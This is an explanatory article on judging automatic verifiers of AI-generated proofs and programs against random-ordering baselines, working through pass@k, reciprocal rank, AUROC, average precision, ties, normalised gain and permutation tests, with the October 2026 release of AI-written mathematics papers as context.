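# Judging automatic verifiers of AI-generated outputs against chance

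## Ranking many AI outputs when few are correct

A verifier is an automatic system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects an AI model's outputs without access to the right answers. People use verifiers because a language model's output depends partly on chance, so a hundred runs on the same problem will produce many different attempts, some right and some wrong. It hardly matters which attempt is picked when the problem is easy and most are right, but on a hard problem perhaps a handful are right, and the batch is of little use without a way to identify them.

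Each attempt at a problem, such as a proof, a program or a short answer, is a candidate, and all the candidates for one problem make up the pool. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) distinguish generating candidates, which determines what solutions are available, from verifying them, which determines which one the user gets. So if the pool contains no correct candidate, no verifier can select one. A better verifier brings the result closer to the best the pool allows, but improving on that requires better candidates.

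From here on, the example is a pool of 100 candidates, 4 of which are correct. A reviewer looking for a correct one has time to read 5.

### From school arithmetic to a general method

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju, Bavarian and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for picking the best of many solutions with a trained verifier. Cobbe and colleagues briefly trained a language model, the generator, on worked solutions to word problems for schoolchildren. They had it produce 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and used those marks to train a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions, ranked them by that probability and returned the top one. Shen and colleagues arrived at a similar design in the same year.

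The problems were easy by today's standards. OpenAI reported that there were about 8,500, each taking two to eight steps to solve. It also reported that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on a test where the system scored 55%. When trained on the full set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same problems but had no verifier. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, and results began to get worse beyond about 400 candidates per problem.

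In their 2021 work, Cobbe and colleagues marked solutions only by their final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct, and the verifier learned partly from bad examples. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check. Such a verifier can still be useful, but if it relies mostly on coarse cues, a much simpler rule might pick up the same ones, and nobody can tell without trying one.

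### What can act as a verifier

Trained scoring models developed directly from the 2021 system. They take a problem and a candidate solution and return a score, either for the finished solution (an outcome verifier) or for each step (a process verifier).

A language model can also act as a judge without special training. It receives the problem, the candidate and some instructions, and returns a grade, a verdict or a preference between two candidates. The judge that Tomihari and Ichikawa use estimates whether the candidate satisfies each criterion on a list, violates it or leaves the matter open, and combines the estimates into one score. It then compares the two leading candidates directly, presenting them in both orders. Tomihari and Ichikawa call the score a heuristic for ranking, not a probability that the candidate is right. Mathematicians already use such judges informally. Tim Gehrunger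 of ETH Zurich, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

Programs can be checked more mechanically, by running them on inputs whose correct outputs are known. A program is usually accepted only if it passes every test, though the share of tests passed can also serve as a rough score. Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program can pass the public tests for a task and fail the private ones.

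Formal proof checkers are the strictest automatic verifiers. They apply only to proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit enough for a computer to follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, starts from basic logical axioms and checks that the chain of reasoning has no gaps. The kernel could have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could read. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had full confidence in the proof.

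Even a proof checker establishes only that a proof proves its formal statement. Somebody still has to check whether that statement means the same as the problem mathematicians care about.

Scoring models and most judges rank the whole pool of candidates, while proof checkers, and tests under the usual all-or-nothing rule, only accept or reject each one. A reviewer can turn scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold, but can't turn verdicts back into scores. If a test suite accepts 15 of the 100 candidates and the reviewer has time for only 5, the tests don't help them choose among the 15.

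### The example in numbers

The pool has N = 100 candidates, of which c = 4 are correct, so the base rate, p = c/N, is 4%. The reviewer has time to check k = 5 candidates, and the five ranked highest are the top-k. For someone who needs only one working proof or program, the relevant outcome is top-k success, meaning that at least one of those five is correct.

An oracle ranks every correct candidate ahead of every incorrect one. In the example, its top five contains all four correct candidates and one incorrect one, so top-k success is certain even though a fifth of what the reviewer reads is wrong. A random ordering ignores what the candidates contain. It achieves top-k success about 19% of the time, which is the share of all possible sets of five that include at least one of the four correct candidates. A ranking that favours incorrect candidates can do worse, but the reviewer can get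 19% without any effort to rank them.

Verifiers that accept or reject candidates require a different pair of metrics. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 3 of the 4 correct candidates and 12 of the 96 incorrect ones. Its TPR is 3/4, or 75%, and its FPR is 12/96, or 12.5%. The FPR has a much larger denominator than the TPR, so even with an FPR of 12.5%, the verifier accepts four times as many incorrect candidates as correct ones.

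All of these quantities require knowing whether each candidate is correct. Research mathematics has no answer key, unlike school arithmetic. OpenAI submitted proof attempts for ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Measuring a verifier on hard problems therefore takes some of the same expert time that the verifier is supposed to save.

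### Why accuracy misleads

The most familiar measure of a verifier is accuracy, the share of candidates it judges correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless when few candidates are correct. If 4 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier that rejects every candidate is 96% accurate but finds none of the correct candidates.

The table compares it with a verifier that accepts four candidates at random and with the verifier from the last example. The random verifier's figures are averages.

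| Verifier | Correct accepted, of 4 | Incorrect accepted, of 96 | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Accepts four at random | 0.16 | 3.84 | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| Accepts 3 correct and 12 incorrect | 3 | 12 | 75% | 12.5% | 87% |

Ranking the three verifiers by accuracy puts them in the wrong order. Only the verifier in the bottom row is useful, because it cuts the pool from 100 candidates to 15 and keeps three of the four correct ones. A reviewer who reads five of those 15 at random has about a 74% chance of finding a correct candidate, compared with 19% for five drawn from the whole pool.

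When 4 of 100 candidates are correct, rejecting all of them is 96% accurate. A verifier that accepts *a* correct candidates and *b* incorrect ones judges *a* + (96 − *b*) candidates correctly, so it beats blanket rejection on accuracy only if more than half of the candidates it accepts are correct. Even a verifier that finds all four correct candidates can wrongly accept no more than three others, an FPR of about 3%. A reviewer with time to check five candidates doesn't need a verifier this strict, because one correct candidate among the five would be enough.

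Accuracy can also miss a perfect ranking. A verifier that gives the four correct candidates a probability of 0.3 each and all the others 0.1 ranks every correct candidate above every incorrect one. But with a threshold of 0.5 it rejects every candidate, so its accuracy is 96%, the same as that of the verifier that rejects everything without opening a file.

### The backlog of October 2026

For years this was mostly a problem for people who build AI systems, since the pools consisted of exercises with known answers. It reached working mathematicians on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 preprints on 372 problems. The results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent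 of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts, very roughly, to $100 to $1,000.

Human validation of the whole batch of OpenAI manuscripts could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. The list of summaries alone runs to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own speciality and found seven of interest and one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because a sign error in one spoiled a construction that the other two relied on. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) predict that mathematicians have too little attention to sort the good papers from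 the bad at this volume.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. An accept-or-reject verifier would then set the reading order, but it could only divide the manuscripts into two groups. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Those would come first, and the other 58% would follow in no particular order, although an expert is most likely to find a mistake among them. The formalised results would still need checking too. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

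Unlike the 100-candidate pool, which covers one problem, the October release covers hundreds, and its base rate is probably far above the pool's 4%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, with errors, possibly serious ones, in some. The published papers were also selected. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant enough, so the 372 problems in the release are about 9% of those attempted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. Without them, outsiders can check the published papers but cannot work out how good the selection was.

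### Beating chance, beating a simple rule, and saving work

A verifier can work in several senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in another. Suppose someone tests a verifier on many pools like the one in the example, and it places a correct candidate in the top five in 30% of them.

A verifier that succeeds in 30% of pools seems to beat random ordering, which succeeds in 19%, but the gap is meaningful only if it was measured on enough pools. With ten pools, 30% is three successes, and chance alone would produce three or more fairly often.

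A verifier that beats random ordering may still be no better than a simple alternative, and a comparison with random ordering can't reveal this. For example, if correct candidates in these pools tend to be shorter, sorting by length might also give 30%. The verifier would then contain real information but not be worth running. The suspicion about coarse heuristics in the 2021 verifiers is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

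Suppose the 30% figure is reliable and no simple rule comes close to it. In the other 70% of pools, the reviewer reads five wrong candidates, and if she stops there, she abandons a pool that contains four correct ones. Whether the verifier is still good enough to save human reading depends on how much a missed proof matters and how valuable another hour of the reviewer's time is, and neither can be determined by testing the verifier alone.

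## What a random ordering achieves

A short counting argument gives the 19% that a random ordering achieves in the example. Similar arguments give the chance value of every other common ranking measure, and people usually quote the wrong value for at least one of them, average precision.

### Counting the ways to fail

Failures are easier to count than successes. The reviewer fails if all five candidates she reads are among the 96 incorrect ones. A random ordering makes every set of five equally likely to be the top five, so the chance of failure is the number of sets with no correct candidate divided by the total number of sets.

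Write binom(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n when order doesn't matter. There are binom(100, 5) = 75,287,520 possible top fives, and binom(96, 5) = 61,124,064 of them contain no correct candidate. A random ordering therefore fails 81.2% of the time and succeeds 18.8% of the time. For any pool,

random top-k success = 1 − binom(N − c, k) / binom(N, k).

In the example this gives 4% for k = 1, 18.8% for k = 5, 34.8% for k = 10 and 59.7% for k = 20. If a pool has fewer than k incorrect candidates, every set of k includes at least one correct candidate, so success is certain.

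We can also calculate this probability by following the reviewer down the list. Her first candidate is wrong with probability 96/100. If it is wrong, 95 of the remaining 99 are wrong, then 94 of 98, and so on. Multiplying 96/100 × 95/99 × 94/98 × 93/97 × 92/96 gives 81.2% again. This method is also better on a computer, because the binomial coefficients become enormous in large pools.

Each factor is a little smaller than the one before, because every wrong candidate that the reviewer discards slightly raises the share of correct ones in the pool. A common shortcut, 1 − (1 − p)^k, ignores this. It assumes that the reviewer puts each candidate back before drawing the next, so it is too low for a reviewer who reads two or more without putting them back. At k = 5 the error is small (18.5% instead of 18.8%), but at k = 20 the shortcut gives 55.8% instead of 59.7%. A verifier with a top-20 success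 of 58% would therefore look better than chance under the shortcut when it is actually worse than a random ordering.

### A published pass@k is already this baseline

Research on AI models that write code uses the same formula under the name pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code, on 164 programming problems with unit tests. Earlier work had generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed. Results from so few samples can vary a lot, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, counted how many passed, and calculated the probability that a random draw of k from the 200 would include at least one that passed. Their formula is 1 − binom(n − c, k) / binom(n, k), averaged over the problems, where n is the number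 of programs generated and c is the number that passed. With n = N, this is random top-k success.

Later descriptions of pass@k make the shuffle easier to see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as the fraction of k-sized draws that contain at least one success. The survey *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) describes generating n candidates and picking k of them at random, which amounts to taking the top k of a shuffled pool. The survey defines c as the number of correct candidates among the k picked, but the formula needs the number among all n. The formula has not changed since 2021, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses it to evaluate generated code.

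A paper that reports pass@k and then tests a verifier on the same pools has already published the random-ordering baseline for top-k success, even if it never mentions random ordering.

Pass@k has a different purpose, which is to describe a model. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) defines it as the probability of getting at least one correct solution from k independent generations. A pool of 200 programs gives only an estimate of that probability, since another 200 could contain a different number of correct ones. But the formula is exact for a reviewer who wants to know what shuffling would achieve on the pool she already has.

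The baseline does have to come from the same pool of outputs the verifier was tested on, and this can be hard to tell from published figures. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, depends on k. For one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If a paper reports each figure at its best temperature, the figures come from different pools, and only those measured at 0.8 can give a baseline for a verifier tested at 0.8. The labels have to match as well. If the verifier's evaluation uses stricter tests than the pass@k figure did, c is smaller and so is the true baseline.

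Pass@k can also be a ceiling, because, as Chen and colleagues note, it equals the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. For a system that generates 100 programs and returns one, chance is pass@1 and the ceiling is pass@100. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample and 77.5% with 100, so a verifier choosing one program from each hundred could raise the success rate from 37.7% to at most 77.5%. For a reviewer who reads k candidates from a larger pool, pass@k is the baseline, since it is the success rate she would get without a verifier.

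### Chance values for the other measures

The expected number of correct candidates in the top k is kc/N, because each of the k places holds a correct candidate with probability c/N. In the example it is 5 × 4/100 = 0.2. This is slightly more than the 18.8% chance of success because about 1.2% of random orderings put two or more correct candidates in the top five. Each of those orderings is one success, but the expected number includes every correct candidate in it.

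For a reviewer who stops at the first correct candidate, the relevant measure is that candidate's rank. The four correct candidates divide the 96 incorrect ones into five runs: one before the first correct candidate, three between neighbours and one after the last. By symmetry, the runs all have the same average length, 96/5 = 19.2, so the first correct candidate has an expected rank of 20.2. With c correct candidates among N, the expected rank is (N + 1)/(c + 1). This average is somewhat higher than the typical rank because a few very unlucky orderings pull it up. In half of all orderings, the first correct candidate appears by rank 16.

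Many papers report the reciprocal of this rank instead, which is 1 if the top candidate is correct, 1/2 if the first correct candidate comes second, and so on. Its chance value is not 1/20.2, or 0.05. For the first correct candidate to be at rank r, the other c − 1 must all come later, which happens with probability binom(N − r, c − 1) / binom(N, c). Weighting each probability by 1/r and adding them up gives

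expected reciprocal rank = c/(N − c + 1) × (H_N − H_{c−1}),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, and H_0 = 0. For the example this is 0.138, nearly three times the naive figure. Just over half of it comes from the lucky orderings that have a correct candidate in the first three places.

AUROC is the simplest case. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the base rate, because a shuffle is equally likely to put a random correct candidate above or below a random incorrect one. AUROC is therefore easy to compare across pools, but it gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Suppose a verifier puts the four correct candidates at ranks 6 to 9. Each outranks 91 of the 96 incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the reviewer who reads five candidates finds none of them. If the correct candidates are instead at ranks 1, 98, 99 and 100, the AUROC is 0.25, far below chance, but the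 first candidate she reads is correct.

People who screen drugs by computer have the same difficulty, since they can test only the compounds near the top of a ranked list. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, concluded that the area under the ROC curve and the average rank of the active compounds are both poor measures when the aim is to find the active compounds early. *Implicit-descriptor ligand-based virtual screening by means of collaborative filtering* also notes that an area above 0.5 suggests a model is better than chance, but that the measure can favour a model that does well only further down the list.

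### Average precision at chance is not the base rate

Average precision is calculated by finding, for each correct candidate in the ranking, the fraction of candidates at or above its rank that are correct, then averaging those fractions. In the example, the expected average precision of a random ordering is about 8.1%, higher than the 4% base rate that people usually quote as the chance value.

Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, reconstructs the reasoning behind using the base rate as the usual figure for a random ordering. In a random ordering, the expected share of correct candidates among the first i is the base rate for every i, so a graph of that share is a flat line and the area under it is the base rate.

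Average precision is calculated only at ranks with a correct candidate, and that candidate itself raises the share of correct candidates up to that rank. The effect is clearest at rank 1, where the candidate is correct in 4% of shuffles. Rank 1 enters the calculation only in those shuffles, and the share is then 100%.

The exact value takes a few steps. Suppose that there is a correct candidate at rank i. It counts as one, and each of the i − 1 places above it holds another correct candidate with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1). The expected share at that rank is therefore

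[1 + (i − 1)(c − 1)/(N − 1)] / i.

In a random ordering a correct candidate is equally likely to be at any rank, so the expected average precision is the mean of this expression over i = 1 to N. The mean of 1/i is H_N/N, and the mean of (i − 1)/i is 1 − H_N/N. Collecting terms gives

expected average precision = (c − 1)/(N − 1) + H_N × (N − c) / (N × (N − 1)).

With N = 100 and c = 4, H_N is about 5.187, the two terms are 0.0303 and 0.0503, and the total is 0.0806.

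Published results agree with this formula. Bestgen lists all ten ways to arrange five documents of which two are relevant, and finds a mean average precision of 0.593, compared with a base rate of 0.40. The formula gives 0.5925. For ten documents with four relevant, his program and the formula both give 0.5285979. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, prove a more general formula for rankings that stop at rank k, which reduces to this one when k = N. Lopes and Bontempi (2014), in *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve*, had already derived the expected curve and the area under it for several ways of joining its points.

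Subtracting the base rate from the formula gives the error from using the base rate as the chance value, (1 − p)(H_N − 1)/(N − 1). This error shrinks as the pool grows. At N = 600 it is just under 0.01 even for a tiny base rate, which fits Bestgen's finding that the two values differ by less than 0.01 from 600 documents upwards. In a pool of 100, the error is only 2 percentage points at a base rate of 50%, which would hardly be noticeable, but it is about 4 points when few candidates are correct. At a base rate of 4%, the true chance value is therefore about 8%. Someone who compared a verifier's average precision of 8% with a baseline of 4% would conclude that it had done twice as well as chance, when it had done no better than a random ordering. With one correct candidate in 100, the true chance value is 5.2%, about five times the base rate.

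A cutoff also changes the baseline. When there are fewer correct candidates than places above the cutoff, Manzhos and colleagues divide by the number of correct candidates. With a cutoff at rank 5, this makes chance 2.4% in the example. Some papers divide by the cutoff, k, instead. Chance is then 1.9%, and an oracle scores only 80%, because there are four correct candidates to fill five places. An average precision is hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the cutoff and the divisor.

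The table collects the chance values for the example, with the oracle's score on each measure.

| Measure | Random ordering | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 success | 18.8% | 100% |
| Correct candidates in the top 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Rank of the first correct candidate | 20.2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.138 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average precision, no cutoff | 8.1% | 100% |

All the figures for random ordering are averages over every possible shuffle. The result of a single shuffle can differ substantially from these averages, and so can the mean result over a few pools.

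### One baseline for each problem

Tests of a verifier normally cover many problems, and the number of correct candidates varies from problem to problem. Using a single base rate, pooled across all the candidates, in the formula can therefore give a badly wrong baseline.

A reviewer reads three candidates from each of two pools of 10. One pool has one correct candidate and the other has nine. With a random ordering, the reviewer finds a correct candidate 30% of the time in the first pool and every time in the second, which has only one incorrect candidate. The average is 65%. Half of the 20 candidates are correct, but a single pool of 10 with half correct would give 91.7%.

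When the pools are the same size, the pooled figure is always at least as high as the true average. Each extra correct candidate adds less to top-k success than the previous one did, so the gain from an easy pool can't make up for the loss from a hard one. A baseline that is too high makes the verifier look worse than it is. Suppose the verifier doubles the success rate on pools like the first, from 30% to 60%. Its average over the two kinds of pool is then 80%, which is above the true baseline of 65% but below the false one of 91.7%.

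Differences this large occur within a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues print three of their 164 problems as examples, and the probabilities that one sample from Codex passes are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Five fresh samples would succeed almost always on the first problem, 61% of the time on the second and 2% on the third, which averages 54%. Using the mean probability of 0.36 for all three problems would give 89% instead. Pass@k avoids this mistake by applying the formula to each problem before averaging.

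The same issue arises with search engines, since some queries have many relevant documents and others almost none. Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, note that some systems filter documents before ranking them. If most of the remaining documents are relevant, even a random ordering scores highly. Feng and Karmaker computed the chance value of nDCG, a score that gives relevant documents more credit the higher they rank, for 10,000 queries from a retired Bing data set. The values varied widely, and many lay between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the usual practice treats chance as zero for every query.

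For some measures, pooling the problems still gives the right baseline. Expected average precision under a random ordering rises by the same amount with each extra correct candidate, so if all pools are the same size and have at least one correct candidate, the average number correct is enough to compute the baseline. The same is true of the expected number of correct candidates in the top k. But computing every baseline problem by problem is easier than remembering which measures allow this shortcut.

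### Tied scores

Many verifiers give the same score to several candidates. A language model that grades proofs out of ten can produce only a few distinct grades, and a test suite that accepts or rejects produces two. Sorting software has to order tied candidates somehow, and it often keeps their order in the file. If the file lists the correct candidates first, a verifier that gives every candidate the same score will appear to rank them perfectly.

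The remedy is to average over all possible orderings of the tied candidates. For top-k success, the counting formula gives this average without any shuffling. If a correct candidate ranks above the tied group that the cutoff falls in, success is certain. Otherwise, let t be the size of the group, s the number of correct candidates in it, and j the number of places left to fill. The reviewer in effect reads j candidates at random from the group, so the success rate is 1 − binom(t − s, j) / binom(t, j).

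Suppose a model gives two candidates 10 out of 10, both wrong, and eight candidates 9 out of 10, two of them correct. The reviewer reads the two top-graded candidates and three of the eight, chosen at random. Her chance of reading at least one correct candidate is 1 − binom(6, 3) / binom(8, 3), or 64%. Software that kept the file's order would report either 0% or 100%. If a verifier gives every candidate the same score, the tied group is the entire pool and the formula returns the chance baseline, as it should.

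AUROC counts each tied pair as half a win. The verifier from the accuracy comparison accepts 3 of the 4 correct candidates and 12 of the 96 incorrect ones. Treating its verdicts as scores of 1 and 0 gives an AUROC of 0.81.

Average precision depends on how the software handles ties. Some software adds a whole tied group to the ranking at once and measures the share of correct candidates only after the last member. If every score is the same, this method gives the base rate, 4% in the example, while breaking the ties at random gives 8.1%. Neither method is wrong, but a verifier with many ties can look worse than chance solely because it was scored by the first method and compared with a baseline from the second.

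### Pools with no correct candidate

If a model fails a problem on all 100 attempts, every ordering of that pool, including the oracle's, has a top-k success of zero. Most of the other measures are undefined because they need at least one correct candidate to rank, to average over or to compare with an incorrect one.

Excluding pools with no correct candidate raises both the verifier's score and its lead over chance. Suppose that 100 of 200 pools have no correct candidate, the other 100 all look like the example, and the verifier achieves 30% top-5 success on those 100. Its lead over chance is 11.2 points (30% against 18.8%) if only those 100 pools are counted and 5.6 points (15% against 9.4%) if all 200 are, although the verifier's output is the same in both cases.

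Both figures are worth reporting. The one without the empty pools is better for comparing two verifiers, since no verifier could have found a correct candidate in those pools. A reviewer deciding how to spend her week needs the figure that includes them, because she can't tell which pools are empty until somebody has checked the candidates. A paper that gives only the first figure should at least state how many pools it dropped.

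At the other extreme, when a pool has so many correct candidates that the top k must include at least one, chance and the oracle both score 100%. These pools produce a result, but they add nothing to a verifier's lead over chance, and a benchmark full of them will make good and bad verifiers look alike.

### From a baseline to a scale

The simplest way to express a verifier's lead over a random ordering is to subtract the chance value from its success rate. Of all the scales, this difference is the closest to what the reviewer cares about. A verifier with 30% top-5 success on pools like the example is 11.2 percentage points ahead, so she finds something on about 11 more problems in every hundred.

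The difference between a verifier's success rate and that of random ordering doesn't show how large the difference could have been. At k = 5, a perfect verifier would lead by 81.2 points, but at k = 50 random ordering already succeeds 94.1% of the time, so no verifier can lead by more than 5.9 points. A small difference may come from a weak verifier or from an easy test.

Drug screening has long used the enrichment factor, which for candidates is the share of correct ones in the top k divided by the base rate, so a value of 1 matches chance. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, a review of the field by Maia, Assis and colleagues (2020), describes it as the number of active compounds found in the top part of a list relative to the number a random search would find, citing Truchon and Bayly. In the example, one correct candidate among five is 20%, five times the base rate of 4%, so the enrichment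 factor is 5. Two correct candidates would give 10.

The factor's maximum is the smaller of 1/p and N/k. If there are at least k correct candidates, they can fill the top k, so the best possible share is 1 and the maximum factor is 1/p. If there are fewer than k, the best possible share is c/k, and dividing that by c/N gives N/k. The table shows how quickly the maximum falls as the reviewer reads more of the example pool.

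| Candidates read (k) | Random top-k success | Largest possible lead, in points | Largest enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 96.0 | 25 |
| 5 | 18.8% | 81.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 34.8% | 65.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 59.7% | 40.3 | 5 |

In the example pool, an enrichment factor of 5 is the highest possible score at k = 20 but a modest one at k = 5. With a base rate of 40%, no verifier could score more than 2.5. Maia and colleagues report the criticism that a measure which depends this much on the mix of compounds describes the experiment more than the method. Fixed labels for its values are therefore risky. *Prodrug-ML*, a 2026 study of drug precursors, uses a scale on which 5 to 20 is "significant" and 20 to 40 is "very high". In a single pool like the example, a verifier needs at least one correct candidate in the top five to reach "significant", which 18.8% of random orderings would also do,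 and it needs all the correct candidates there to reach "very high".

Truchon and Bayly point out that the enrichment factor also does not depend on the order of candidates on either side of the cutoff. A verifier that ranks one correct candidate first gets the same score as one that ranks it fifth, if both ranks are within the cutoff.

A verifier can have an above-chance average enrichment factor and even so do worse than chance for a reviewer who needs only one correct candidate. Suppose one verifier places exactly one correct candidate in the top five in 40% of pools and none in the rest, while another places all four correct candidates there in 10% of pools and none in the rest. Both have an average enrichment factor of 2, twice what chance would give, but the second gives the reviewer a correct candidate in the top five less often than a random ordering would.

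One fix, which Maia and colleagues credit to von Korff and co-workers, is to divide the enrichment factor by its maximum. The result never exceeds 1, but a random ordering still averages more than zero. It averages 1/20 in the example and 1/2.5, or 0.4, when the base rate is 40% and the top k can all be correct.

Normalised gain fixes both ends of the scale. It is

(verifier − random) / (oracle − random),

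and it works for any of the measures, including rank, where lower is better. Chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. The verifier with 30% top-5 success has a normalised gain of 11.2/81.2, or about 14%, so it covers roughly a seventh of the distance from a shuffle to an oracle.

Feng and Karmaker applied this formula to search rankings from eight methods. One of them, LambdaMART, had an nDCG of 0.436 for the top five results on the Bing data and 0.393 on a second collection. Normalisation lowered these similar scores to 0.367 and 0.163, because a random ordering would achieve much of the original score on the second collection. Normalisation changed the conclusions about which method was better mainly on queries where the methods had little lead over random order. On the 1,000 Bing queries with the smallest lead, the original and normalised scores disagreed about whether a difference between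 methods was statistically significant in 46 of 140 comparisons. On the full set of 10,000 queries, they never disagreed.

The scale is not symmetric around zero. In the example, a verifier that never puts a correct candidate in the top five has a normalised gain of −23%, because random ordering is only 18.8 points above zero. When a ranking is worse than chance, Feng and Karmaker divide by the random value instead, which makes the lowest possible score −1. This is tidier, but negative and positive scores then have different units.

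With many pools, it is best to average the results of the verifier, the random ordering and the oracle separately across pools, then divide once. Computing a gain for each pool fails when chance and the oracle are equal, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Dividing once also keeps empty pools from changing the gain. With half of the 200 pools empty, the gain is 5.6/40.6, still about 14%.

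A normalised gain should always be reported with the name of its measure. The ranking with its correct candidates at ranks 6 to 9 has a gain of 90% on AUROC, 26% on average precision and −23% on top-5 success. A normalised gain also hides the absolute improvement. At k = 50, a verifier that raises success from 94.1% to 94.9% has the same 14% gain as the one that raises it from 18.8% to 30%, but it adds fewer than one success per hundred problems. With a lead of only 0.8 points, a chance result on a single pool in a test of 100 is enough to erase the gain.

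## Testing whether a verifier's lead over chance is real

To judge whether a verifier's lead over random ordering is real, we calculate how often a verifier whose scores are unrelated to correctness would get a lead at least as large by luck. In a test on ten pools like the example, such a verifier would get three or more top-5 successes 29% of the time.

### The permutation test

The assumption under test, or null hypothesis, is that within each pool the scores carry no information about which candidates are correct. If it holds, the four correct labels in the example could have landed on any four of the 100 candidates with equal probability. A computer can imitate this:

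1. Compute the chosen measure for the verifier in each pool and average it over the pools.
2. Within each pool, leave the scores alone and shuffle the labels, so that the pool keeps its number of correct candidates but they fall at random.
3. Recompute the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the shuffles that did at least as well as the verifier. Add one to that count, add one to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second.

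The result is the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Adding one counts the real labels as one of the possible shuffles, so p is never zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 0.0001. The test is one-sided because it counts only results at least as good as the verifier's. It works for any measure and any mixture of pools.

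### One pool

Some measures need no shuffling because their null distribution (the spread of results that chance alone would give) is already known. For top-5 success in one pool, a random ordering succeeds 18.8% of the time. That is the p-value of a hit, so a single hit is weak evidence.

AUROC uses the position of every correct candidate. Under the null hypothesis it averages 0.5, and if no scores are tied its standard deviation is

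√[(N + 1) / (12c(N − c))].

In the example, the standard deviation is √(101/4,608), or about 0.148. The null distribution is roughly a bell curve, with 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of 0.5, so a single pool needs an AUROC of about 0.74 to pass. At that threshold, correct candidates outrank an average of about 71 of the 96 incorrect ones.

The verifier that ranked its four correct candidates 6th to 9th passes easily. Of the 3,921,225 ways to place four correct candidates among 100, only 717 give an AUROC at least as high, so p is about 0.0002. This one pool is enough to show that the verifier's scores contain information, even though a reviewer who reads only the top five candidates finds no correct ones.

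The null distribution of average precision is harder to work with. Manzhos and colleagues derive its mean and variance, which in the example give a mean of 8.1% and a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points. The distribution is lopsided because the 4% of shuffles that put a correct candidate first all score above 25%. Lopes and Bontempi study the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision, and approximate its null distribution with a beta distribution, which can also be lopsided. They note that earlier work had relied on simulation.

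### Twenty pools

With twenty pools like the example, random ordering gets 3.8 top-5 hits on average. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in twenty tosses of a coin that lands heads 18.8% of the time. Random ordering gets seven or more hits with probability 0.066 and eight or more with probability 0.023. The verifier therefore needs eight hits, more than twice the chance average, to beat chance at the 5% level. The lead required on AUROC is much smaller. A mean of 0.55 or a little more is enough, because the standard deviation of the average over twenty pools is only 0.033.

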